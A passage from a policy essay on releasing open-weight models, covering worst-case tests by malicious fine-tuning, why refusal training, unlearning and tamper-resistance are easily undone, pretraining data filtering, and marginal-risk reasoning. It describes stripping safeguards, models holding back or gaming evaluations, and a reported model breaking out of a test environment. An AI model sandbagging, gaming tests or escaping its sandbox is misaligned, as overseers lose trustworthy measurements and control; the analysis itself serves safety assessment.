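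A developer who tested only the original models would have found them about equally dangerous at every size, because the larger models knew more but were also better at refusing. Safety training reduced the models' compliance but left their knowledge in place, which is strong evidence against using refusal rates to clear an open model for release.

The exact size of the gap deserves less weight. The benchmark's questions have four options, so a model that complied with everything and knew nothing would still score about 0.25. If the stripped models of every size had complied equally often, the rise in accuracy from 55% to 85% would have widened the gap by only about half. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that the product of accuracy and compliance is a proxy, and may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They studied only two model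 families, both with fairly simple safeguards.

In the same study, removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing them by editing the weights directly, without further training, did little damage. A developer who tried only one method in a worst-case test might mistake the damage it caused for a limit of the model.

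### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Dombrowski and colleagues did not try to make the models more skilled. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried both to remove a model's safeguards and to make it more skilled, using a method they called malicious fine-tuning. They worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight gpt-oss reasoning models, before OpenAI released the pair in August 2025.

OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own system for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. They did not release the modified weights.

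OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google's Framework, tracks three categories of risk. Wallace and colleagues tested two of them, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the third, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the "High" level and they thought further training was unlikely to help much. A model rated High in biology would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Unlike Google, OpenAI had already treated a hosted product, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached its main biological threshold.

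The first stage of training brought the refusal rate close to zero while keeping general ability intact. The second stage added skill in each domain. For biology, the team trained the model on specialist material and on using a web browser. For cyber security, it used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a flaw in a computer system to find hidden text.

The team compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and of OpenAI o3, a closed reasoning model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology it used a version of o3 that did not refuse. The expert scores in the table come from Wallace and colleagues and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

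| Biology test | Experts' score | Strengthened gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with the open models within the margin of error |
| Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people rarely write down | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for a strong individual | Between the two expert scores, similar to Kimi K2 |
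| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts and o3, clearly above the open models |

The original gpt-oss scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so testing the released version would not have shown that the model could outperform experts. The model was much weaker at debugging laboratory work, even after training aimed at that weakness. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser. The added biological training seems to have contributed less.

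Wallace and colleagues report that the strengthened model did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except the multiple-choice one, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first on that test too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further benchmarks, and Wallace and colleagues say that on average the strengthened model performed similarly to o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The model card describes a broader SecureBio assessment, which included biological design tasks and manual red teaming, and places the model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3 in biology is fair on the evidence as a whole, but the margin was small and some tests showed none.

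Malicious fine-tuning barely improved gpt-oss's performance in cyber security. On professional-level challenges the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks that required a sequence of attack steps, every model scored zero without hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped. Most failures were general ones, such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. Other methods of raising the score added at most four points each. The team estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate, which might be practical when searching software offline but would be hard to hide on a live system.

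OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had a one-hour session with the research team. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked highly urgent. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols and created the test on unpublished protocols, whose answers the model could not have seen online. It declined to apply a stronger set-up for repeated attempts to every evaluation because it expected little gain.

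OpenAI also kept the test on published protocols as part of its threshold, despite a recommendation to drop it because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. The decision matters because OpenAI's argument that the model was below High depends heavily on the model's weakness at debugging protocols. The new test showed the same weakness, so the argument is stronger than it would have been with the older test alone.

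OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either domain, even after fine-tuning with the company's best methods. OpenAI also concluded that the release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, because another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

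This is a much better basis for a release than a refusal rate, and OpenAI's decision was defensible on the evidence it had. The study is less informative about the buffer. The strengthened model performed at or below o3, which puts it under the High threshold only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly, and does not show how far under. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the gap may have been small. Better tools could close it after the release, when OpenAI could no longer respond.

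### Stronger open models since then

Open models have improved since August 2025, so the reassuring cyber results for gpt-oss may not carry over to newer ones. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that in July 2026 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's internal tests between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The newer evidence on long tasks comes from only a handful of simulated networks, and the institute considers it weaker than the evidence from its larger set of short tasks. These comparisons indicate how capable a model attackers can now start with, but not how much malicious fine-tuning could add. It might add more than it did to gpt-oss if newer models no longer have the general weaknesses that limited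 that model.

According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then broadened access through an API, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They give no scores in their account of the release and do not mention whether the partners fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous. Elsewhere in the same document, they call worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases. Z.AI has therefore endorsed the right test, but this account does not establish that GLM-5.3 passed it.

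*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends that, before release, developers of specialised biology models also evaluate how they perform after adversarial fine-tuning, along with their ability to generate hazardous sequences or evade screening. These models could matter for a decision about a general chatbot too, if it can operate them as tools.

### How a worst-case test can mislead

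The most obvious danger is that testers put in too little effort and underestimate what the model can do. Wallace and colleagues had OpenAI's training system and a large budget, yet they list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and covered some skills poorly. They used simple tools, although other researchers had improved cyber performance by dividing work among several agents. They did not train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data. A smaller developer would probably fall further short, so its failure to raise a model's score would be weaker evidence that nobody else could.

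Testing without tools causes a similar error. The Safety Gap Toolkit measures knowledge with multiple-choice questions that the model answers without searching the web or running software. That is adequate for studying refusals but would be a poor basis for an inability safety case. The comparison models need the same care. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models, so they underestimated what those models could do at their worst. This exaggerates the extra danger of gpt-oss, which is safer than understating it, but makes the comparison less precise.

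Proxy tasks can overstate or understate what a model can do. A model may do well on written questions about laboratory work and still be little help to a novice doing that work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* raises the problem that scores can also be too high because the test questions resemble material in the training data. A low score may reflect a badly chosen task. Low scores are most convincing when the proxy is clearly easier than the harmful act it represents. Every model failed in OpenAI's simulated networks, which was informative because those networks were simpler than real corporate systems.

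A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish evaluations from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Holding back during a test makes a model look safer than it is, and finding the answers by a shortcut makes it look more capable. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions, and saw no cheating with the browser in its cyber tests. Holding back is harder to detect. Shah and colleagues suggest active elicitation to check whether a model has been altered to fail its evaluations. Training that rewards correct answers should make deliberate failure harder to sustain, but it may not prevent it, particularly if evaluators have too few good examples to train on.

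Even a well-designed test gives noisy scores. Some of OpenAI's scores had margins of error of several percentage points, so a difference of one or three points between two models should not decide a release. If the strengthened version of a model comes that close to a threshold, the developer should act as though the model has reached it.

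## Checking whether any protection lasts in released weights

If a worst-case test puts a model above a capability level, the developer can release its weights with confidence only if some protection inside them will survive attempts to remove it. Google assumes that little protection will survive. The evidence for this is strong for refusals but less clear for some other protections, so a developer has to check each kind separately.

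### Refusals are still easy to remove

The research that Google DeepMind cites dates from 2023. Shah and colleagues cite Gopal and colleagues for the statement that fine-tuning can often remove a number of safeguards. In their discussion of elicitation, they cite Qi and colleagues for the stronger claim that someone who can modify a model can easily remove its safeguards. They cite the same paper for the finding that training data can look harmless and still have this effect. Both papers are now dated because they concern models several generations old.

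Newer studies also suggest that safeguards in released weights don't last. FAR.AI's tests of Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 and OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, both published in 2025, produced models that refused very little. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues reviewed attempts to make models resist such changes and found that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer could consistently undo the protections. A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch takes far more of them. Tse and colleagues (2026) write that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that current safeguards typically fail across the range of changes that someone with the weights might make.

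People can also weaken a model's protections by accident. In the guidance that Help Net Security covered, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its protections without changing its performance on ordinary tasks. A hospital that adapted a model to its own records might therefore make it less cautious and see no sign of this in its daily work.

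It has been hard to compare how well different models resist tampering because earlier studies used different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. Claims that one model was more resistant than another therefore often had little support. *TamperBench* (2026) introduces a common set of tests covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering.

### Why refusal training is shallow

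A model learns its facts and skills, including dangerous ones, in pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes pre-training as giving a model capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and post-training as making them usable. On this view, refusal training, which is part of post-training, teaches the model when not to use a capability but doesn't remove it.

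Shah and colleagues cite two studies that support this account. Jain and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning creates only a thin "wrapper" around what a model could already do. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of a reply. Each token depends on those before it, so a reply that opens with an apology will usually continue as a refusal. Developers can therefore get reliable refusals by changing little more than how replies begin, so later fine-tuning has little to undo.

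If this account is right, more refusal training of the same kind will make a hosted model more dependable but do little for one whose weights are released. FAR.AI's results fit this account, since the models kept their knowledge when they lost their refusals.

### A standard for real removal

Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for capability suppression. A developer has completely removed a capability if the resources needed to restore it (R) are about equal to those needed to create it in a comparable model that never had it (N). A ratio R/N close to 1 means the developer has removed the capability, and a ratio close to 0 means the developer has only hidden it.

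Suppose that teaching some area of virology to a model never trained on it would cost $50,000 in data and computing power. If an attacker can restore the skill for $500 after the developer has suppressed it, the ratio of the second cost to the first is 0.01, and the model must have kept nearly all of the knowledge. A low score on a virology test before the attack would not have shown this.

The standard has two limits as a guide to release. First, it compares two costs but doesn't account for whether an attacker can afford either. If a criminal group can afford $50,000, it can acquire the capability even after complete removal. Second, measuring N requires another model that never learned the subject, and a company would rarely pay to train a frontier model twice just to make the comparison. Researchers can do this with small models, which provide nearly all the evidence.

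Shah and colleagues accept that a protection that falls short of the standard can still be useful, because making a capability harder to restore reduces risk. They think this applies particularly to closed models, where the provider's other safeguards can supplement a modest protection.

### Unlearning mostly hides knowledge

In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model a little further to ruin its performance on texts about a dangerous subject while preserving its performance on other texts. One well-known method, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to dangerous text towards a random pattern and holds its response to other text steady. Rathi and Radford consider RMU at or close to the best method available.

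A model that appears to have lost hazardous knowledge through unlearning recovers it quickly. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. Those examples could not have taught the model the dangerous subject, so the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. The survey reports the conclusion that unlearning is no more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning, since both mostly obscure a model's knowledge.

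*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests by Deeb and Roger in which more than 88% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge came back. It also cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose can undo unlearning. Shah and colleagues had already described it as contested whether any of these methods truly removes knowledge. Given the later research, a developer has little reason to rely on unlearning alone to protect a model whose weights are released.

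### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers try to make the protection hard to remove. While training the model, they simulate attempts to fine-tune the protection away, then adjust the weights so that those attempts achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a prominent version in 2024. Tse and colleagues describe the aim of this work as making removal require effort closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few steps of fine-tuning. This aim is more ambitious than Shah and colleagues' standard.

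Qi and colleagues re-tested the claims in another 2024 study, on the durability of safeguards, and Che and colleagues did so in 2025. According to O'Brien and colleagues, both found that the method of Tamirisa and colleagues held up poorly against fine-tuning, and that the treated models wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their own experiments because it was expensive and delicate to run.

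The re-tests also exposed a weakness in how researchers check such defences. A protection's designers may try a few attacks, see them fail and report that it is robust, when a slightly different attack would have succeeded. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports the same problem with unlearning. Its experiments covered several well-known methods, including some claimed to be robust, and none prevented a model from relearning hazardous biology once the testers had searched widely enough for effective training settings.

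Defences against fine-tuning can also leave models vulnerable to simpler attacks. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out that these defences assume an attacker has to teach the model something harmful, although pre-training already gives a model a great deal of knowledge. In their tests, well-known attacks that need no fine-tuning raised the success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests. The low end of that range suggests that some protection remained in some cases, but a developer can't choose which attack people will use.

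Immunisation, a newer approach, tries to change the weights so that later training on the dangerous subject makes little progress. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, using four-option questions on hazardous biology. After ordinary unlearning, the model answered about 26% correctly, which is what guessing would produce. Training on sixty examples from the subject raised that to 63%. With immunisation added, the same sixty examples raised it only to 36%.

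That is a real improvement, but the paper's conclusion that immunisation effectively prevents recovery is too strong. The immunised model still ended above chance, and the attack used only sixty examples. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls tamper-resistant methods promising but so far hard to make robust. A developer deciding whether to release weights can therefore count these methods as an extra obstacle, but not as the reason a dangerous model is safe to publish.

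### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues, of the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

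Their filter has two stages. A program checks each document for specialist terms, which the team extracted with a language model from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents pass this check and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then reads the rest and rejects those it judges dangerous. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the term check, about 8% of the total.

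The team tested the models on the biology questions from the benchmark that FAR.AI used. They first cleaned up the questions, because a model could score 46% by choosing the longest of the four answers. In a harder version, where the model judged each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to teach the missing biology back, with up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models showed substantial resistance throughout, which the team describes as more than ten times better than that of the post-training protections it compared. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge, but it rapidly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal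 response to dangerous subjects.

This difference arises because someone who removes a refusal uncovers an ability the model already has, whereas someone attacking a model trained on filtered data has to supply what it never learned. Google's warning that a holder of the weights may be able to remove "any" safeguard therefore does not describe filtering well. The danger may still be the same if the missing knowledge is easy to supply.

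O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who could run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good data to be harder to get. The benchmark and its accompanying texts are fairly harmless substitutes for truly dangerous material, yet they reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce, and collecting the dangerous material itself would take rarer expertise. A group with its own biologists would find this easier but would also need the model less.

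The team also tried to strengthen the protection by adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

#### Finer filters and active suppression

Rathi and Radford tested filtering training data by individual token instead of by whole document. If an article about farming mentions a disease in one sentence, their method can exclude that sentence from training and keep the rest. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too small to show dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

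On medical text, their largest model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how little medicine the models learned in training. To measure how hard it would be to teach them medicine later, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched an unfiltered model. The table shows how much text this took for the largest models, compared with unlearning.

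| Protection | Fine-tuning text needed, relative to unlearning with RMU |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, where the model sees the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them | 3 |
| Token filtering, where a blank marker replaces the medical tokens | 13 |

Before the attack, the unlearned model showed far less of the knowledge than the filtered ones did, but it caught up soonest, so a developer who compared only their scores at release would have picked the weakest protection.

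Document filtering's small lead over unlearning contrasts with the advantage of more than tenfold that O'Brien and colleagues found. The teams used different subjects, model sizes, rival methods and measures of recovery, so their results do not directly conflict, but the larger figure may not carry over to another model. Rathi and Radford also found that, as models grew, an attacker needed less fine-tuning relative to the computing power used for the original training. This ratio fell for both methods, though more steeply for unlearning, and frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments.

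In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, alternating ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately worsened the model's predictions on the unwanted subject, again medicine. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as a model trained with filtering alone. This result goes beyond Shah and colleagues' standard, because a well-filtered model is roughly one that never learned the subject, and the suppressed model was harder to teach than that. Suppression trades off against performance on the text the developer wants to keep, though Glarou and Jaggi found that the trade-off improved as models grew.

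All these methods depend on labelling text correctly, and filters make mistakes. Rathi and Radford found that filtering is highly sensitive to wrong labels. A developer can compensate by setting the filter to remove more, but the model then loses some useful knowledge. Shah and colleagues discuss an alternative called gradient routing, which steers the learning of an unwanted skill into one part of the network that the developer later deletes. What the network learns from dangerous text that the filter missed may still end up in that part. Gradient routing has outperformed filtering in simple settings with faulty labels, but Shah and colleagues do not know how much it would reduce the model's general ability.

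Several companies, including Google, say they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the frontier developers who had mentioned filtering dangerous content explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Without those details, an outsider judging an open release cannot give a filter much credit.

### What users can supply themselves

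Filtering limits what a model learns in training, but a user can still supply information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them answer poorly even with the abstract, so the two protections complement each other. But combining fine-tuning with the supplied text defeated the protections in every model.

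Search tools can automatically supply a filtered model with text containing the knowledge it lacks. OpenAI's tests had already shown that much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from giving it a browser. A filtered model that can search the web is missing only information that is not online or that it cannot recognise as relevant.

O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search tool can find the dangerous information, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model may give little extra help. This is fair for a model that only repeats what it reads, but less reassuring for one that can compare many papers, spot an error in a procedure and explain it to a novice. The experiments used small models with no instruction training, so they can't show how well a frontier model would reason about a subject that its developer had left out of its training data.

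This weakness can be an advantage when a provider hosts the model. The provider could train it on filtered data and connect it to a specialist database only for vetted scientists. If the weights are published, anyone can connect the model to whatever database they have.

### Skills that a filter cannot separate

Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but less well for general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues compared their results with other teams' attempts to filter out toxic text, which sometimes left models easier to manipulate into harmful replies. They suspect that a model needs no specialist facts to be abusive or to try to fulfill a harmful request, so removing examples does not remove the ability.

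Cyber attacks raise a related problem because they rely on skills that software engineers and network defenders also need, such as reading code, finding faults, writing programs and working patiently through a long task. A developer could filter collections of attack code out of the training data, but a model that learned to program well from the remaining text would still have most of the skills an attacker wants. The attacker could also supply much of the missing information by giving the model the software it is meant to break into.

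OpenAI's work on gpt-oss supports the same conclusion. The model was held back in cyber tests mostly by general weaknesses, so ordinary progress in making models better at work would also make them better at cyberattacks. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities. Until they do, a developer can't tell which content to remove to prevent cyber skill without badly damaging the model's programming ability.

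### Where a capable model might keep its protection

Biology is the best candidate for filtering training data, because much of the relevant knowledge is specialised, and O'Brien and colleagues removed it from the training data without measurable harm to other subjects. Google's CBRN level also concerns people with low to medium resources, who are the least able to assemble expert training data themselves. A developer could reasonably consider publishing a strong general model whose biological ability stays below that level because it never learned the necessary material.

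The worst-case test for a model trained on filtered data has to include the attacks that filtering is weakest against. Evaluators would fine-tune the model on relevant text, give it search tools and papers, and then do both together. Simply answering questions from a supplied paper should not count as failure, since the reader has the paper too. The test should measure how much further a novice gets with the model than with the same papers and an ordinary search engine. It should also allow for a skilled group restoring the knowledge once and sharing the result, since others could then use the restored model without repeating the work.

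None of these experiments shows that a frontier model would pass. Thinking Machines Lab, which releases its own open models, describes using data curation to reduce knowledge-dependent dangers as an active research question, not an established solution, in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Filtering may suit chemical, radiological and nuclear threats for similar reasons, but the experiments covered only biology and medicine. Specialised biology models need separate tests because findings about language models may not carry over to them, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

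None of these protections gives a lasting defence against misuse for cyber attacks, unless the developer is willing to release a model that is poor at programming. The same problem applies to models that could speed up AI research, which also depends on coding and general reasoning. It probably applies to harmful manipulation too, because persuasion draws on ordinary language and knowledge of people, though the filtering experiments did not test this.

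Publishing a model's weights releases all of its skills at once, so protection in one domain can't make up for missing protection in another. If a model has reached the cyber level, even a perfect biology filter does not make its weights safe to publish. One option, which Shah and colleagues discuss for hosted services, is to train two versions. Ordinary users get a version without the dangerous skill, and vetted users reach the full model through a separate, secured channel. A developer could publish the first version and host the second, but only if it can leave the dangerous skill out of the first.

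## Comparing the added risk with open models already available

Even if a model has reached a capability level and safeguards built into its weights won't last long, its developer can argue that publishing it would add little risk, because people who want dangerous help can already download another model that provides it. Withholding the new model would then prevent no attacks and would deny it to honest users. OpenAI relied partly on this reasoning when it published gpt-oss, and Google's deployment condition allows for it.

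The argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do. For a particular harm, such as a severe cyber attack within the next year,

marginal risk = P(harm if the developer publishes) − P(harm if it withholds)

where everything else, including other companies' models, is the same in both cases. If the chance of the attack is 3.0% with the release and 2.9% without it, the marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, although the total risk is thirty times larger. Where attacks might differ greatly in scale, a developer should compare expected harm instead of probability.

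The added risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on which other models the developer compares it with. The developer can count models that people can already download, which anyone can check. It may also want to count models it expects rivals to publish soon, but that is a forecast. A claim that a dangerous capability is available anyway can refer to either group, and the evidence for each is quite different.

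### Why advocates of open models ask for a comparison

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to name the threat, estimate how large it is without open models, and describe existing defences. They then ask for evidence of the risk that open models add, an assessment of how easily society could defend against it, and the assumptions behind the estimate.

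A researcher can easily show that an open model writes convincing phishing emails. To show marginal risk, the researcher would also have to find that these emails fool more people than the ones criminals already write, and that spam filters and browser warnings fail to stop them. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyber attacks and disinformation, and found it was not good enough to establish how much risk open models added. However, they judged that open image generators had already added considerable risk in the case of sexual images of real people made without their consent.

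The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It advised the government not to restrict the open models then available, but to collect evidence so that it could act if the risks grew. It thought the existing evidence was too weak to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good.

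Both publications assessed the models of 2024, so their method has held up better than their findings. The method is sound because almost any useful technology looks dangerous if nobody asks what people could do without it. The dispute is mostly about who has to supply the evidence. Kapoor and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim that open models are dangerous. Under a threshold policy like Google's, once a model reaches a CCL, the burden moves to the developer, who has to write a safety case. A lack of proof that a release would add risk is a reasonable ground for a government not to ban a whole class of models, but a much weaker one for a company to publish a model that it has already found to be dangerous.

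Developers' own rules now include the same comparison. METR's (2025) sample safety framework exempts models inferior to open-weight models on the market from the duty to guard unreleased weights. The exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available to download for free.

### Google's two baselines

Google defines its misuse levels by comparing a model with a world without generative AI, but it may consider other public models when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk.

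Suppose that the chance of a severe attack would be 1.0% a year without generative AI. Open models from other companies have raised it to 3.0%, and publishing a new Google model of similar ability would raise it to 3.1%. The new model would still reach the CCL, because on its own it would give attackers far more help than they would have without AI. But Google could say the release adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, which it might well accept.

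Both baselines are useful. A level fixed against a world without generative AI doesn't change as the industry advances, so Google can't avoid testing a model or writing a safety case by pointing to its rivals. The comparison with other public models keeps the company from imposing burdensome restrictions that protect nobody. But that comparison can decide the outcome, and its baseline rises with every dangerous model that anyone publishes.

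Google limits the comparison in some ways. Its example refers to a "non-Google" model at the same capability level, so on that wording Google could not justify a new open model by citing one it had published. Google also leaves other companies' models out of its list of considerations for deploying a model that could speed up or automate AI research, though it still allows comparisons with their security.

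The same example fits a hosted model better than an open one. Google describes a rival with less effective safeguards than the model under assessment, and says that deploying its own model is then less likely to increase risk materially. A closely monitored Google service would fit this example if the rival had published its weights. If Google published its own weights too, people could strip the safeguards from both models, and Google's would no longer be better protected. Google could still point to the rival's capabilities, but not to its weaker safeguards.

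Google also says that before any external deployment, a reviewer should decide whether the safeguards have reduced the "increase in likelihood of harm" to an acceptable level. This amounts to assessing marginal risk, though Google doesn't call it that. Google doesn't say how large an increase is acceptable, or whether the reviewer should add up the increases from earlier releases.

### How small increases accumulate

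Cumulative risk matters because releases that each look harmless can together do a great deal of damage. If ten developers publish models one after another, and each raises the existing risk by 10%, the total risk ends up about 2.6 times as high as it was at the start.

| Release | Total risk, where 1 is the risk before any release | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.13 |
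| 7 | 1.95 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.24 |

If each release raises the risk by 10% over the models already available, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1^10). Every developer could truthfully report an increase of only 10%, even though the last release added more than twice as much risk as the first. If the developers had instead agreed never to exceed the starting risk by more than 50%, the fifth release would have broken the limit. For all ten releases to stay within it, each could have raised the risk by only about 4%.

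Defenders of open release can fairly reply that real models often duplicate one another, and that an attacker who has one good model gains very little from a second of the same quality. If the nine later models in the example were effectively copies of the first, the total risk would stay near 1.10. Withholding the tenth would protect nobody, and researchers and businesses that would have used it would lose some benefit.

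This reply holds for a model that is no better at the dangerous task than one people can already download. It fails when each model is slightly better than the last, because the best model available to an attacker keeps improving. In practice, these cases can be hard to tell apart. If a test has a margin of error of three points and each new model scores two points higher than the last, every developer can honestly call its model about as capable as the last one. After ten releases, the best open model would be 20 points better.

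A developer can guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed reference, such as the best open model of two years earlier, and recording the total change. Google's definition of the CCLs already uses a fixed reference, a world without generative AI. Google could ask reviewers to assess the total increase in risk over that reference as well as the increase from the release under review.

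Two models with equal test scores may also differ in ways that matter to an attacker. One may run on a good desktop computer while the other needs a room full of specialised machines. One may be easier to fine-tune, or come with better instructions and software. If Google released a compact model as capable as a rival's enormous one, many people who could not run the rival's model would gain the capability, and a comparison of test scores would not show this.

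Evaluators should compare the models in the same dangerous domain, after putting equal effort into strengthening each one, and should include the cost of running and altering them. OpenAI erred on the side of caution with gpt-oss by strengthening only its own model. A developer that strengthened only the rival models could make almost any release appear to add little or no risk.

Marginal risk is also more useful for a company's release decision than for government policy. It measures the difference one release would make, which is the company's responsibility, but a government has to consider the total risk. If existing open models have already made some kind of attack too likely, the next release may add almost nothing, yet the situation may still call for action, such as better defences or a rule that applies to every developer.

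### How far behind the closed models they are

The added risk depends on how good open models already are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged the best closed ones by about four months. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills.

A developer can use these figures to estimate how much sooner a release would give attackers a given level of capability. Releasing a model about as good as today's best open models adds little risk, because attackers can already download similar ones. If Google published the weights of a model equal to the best closed ones, attackers would have that model roughly four months before they could expect to download anything similar.

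Withholding a model's weights can reduce risk even if a rival publishes an equivalent model four months later. Suppose that publishing some capability raises the chance of a severe attack by 3 percentage points a year until defenders adapt. If defenders are already preparing and will be ready by a fixed date, the four-month delay removes about 1 point of risk. If they begin only after the capability becomes public, the delay postpones the period of exposure without shortening it. Withholding therefore helps most when the developer also uses the time to warn and equip defenders.

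An average lag is less useful for judging a particular domain, because an open model might trail by six months overall but lead in one dangerous skill, or the reverse. The estimates also describe a period in which Chinese companies published most of their strong models. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. If those companies start to withhold their best models, the lag will probably grow, and a developer still using the four-month figure would underestimate the risk its release adds.

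More recent reports give some idea of what the strongest open models can do. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Bloomberg) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at the AI Security Institute. The model did not try to breach other companies' websites, but Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026) reports that the researchers said the test showed it had no cyber safeguards. The security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

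The CrowdStrike finding shows that criminals use open models, which some earlier discussions treated as hypothetical. It does not show how many of the attacks would have failed without the model, or whether the hackers could have switched to another. Kapoor and colleagues would ask both questions, and a developer needs at least rough answers before it uses such an incident as evidence for or against releasing its own model's weights.

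### Whether one company's restraint protects anyone

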